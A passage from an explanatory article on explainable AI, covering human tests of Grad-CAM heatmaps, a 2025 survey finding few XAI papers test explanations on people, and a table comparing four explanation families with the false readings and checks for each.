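Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The groups were too small to establish much, but expertise did not obviously make the heatmaps more helpful.

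Finally, they checked three automatic scores that are higher when a heatmap overlaps more with a hand-drawn box around the object. The scores' correlation with people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22, so a developer cannot use them in place of a test with people.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Such tests appear to be rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research papers. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". The team read those 253 papers and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

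The true share is probably higher, because the team did not read the other 18,001 papers. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed closely by words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested an explanation on users.

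By both figures, most methods are untested, and the existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Many only measured whether people found an explanation explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad one.

Suh and colleagues call testing on people the gold standard for claims of explainability. They are right about claims that an explanation helps someone, but such tests cannot settle whether the explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue.

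### The four families side by side

None of these studies tested distillation on the same faults as the other families, so their results cannot be used to rank all four. An analyst can still choose a family by the question it answers and the mistake a reader is most likely to make with it.

| Family | Question it answers | Access needed | Typical false reading | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
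| Input attribution | How much did each part of this input contribute, compared with a reference input? | Outputs, or gradients for some methods | "The tag is bright, so the model relies on it." | Add and remove the tag, and see whether the decision changes |
| Training examples | Which past cases shaped this output, or resemble this input? | Training data, with gradients, activations or the means to retrain | "This case looks like mine, so it caused the decision." | Retrain without the top-ranked cases, then without the same number of random ones |
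| Concepts | Does a direction that stands for a named idea affect the output? | Activations, often gradients, and examples of the concept | "The medical concepts look normal, so there is no shortcut." | Test suspected shortcuts by name, using cases that separate them from proper evidence |
| Distillation | Which simpler rule gives nearly the same outputs? | Outputs on many inputs | "The rule matches the decisions, so the model follows it." | Compare the two on the disputed case and on inputs where rival rules disagree |
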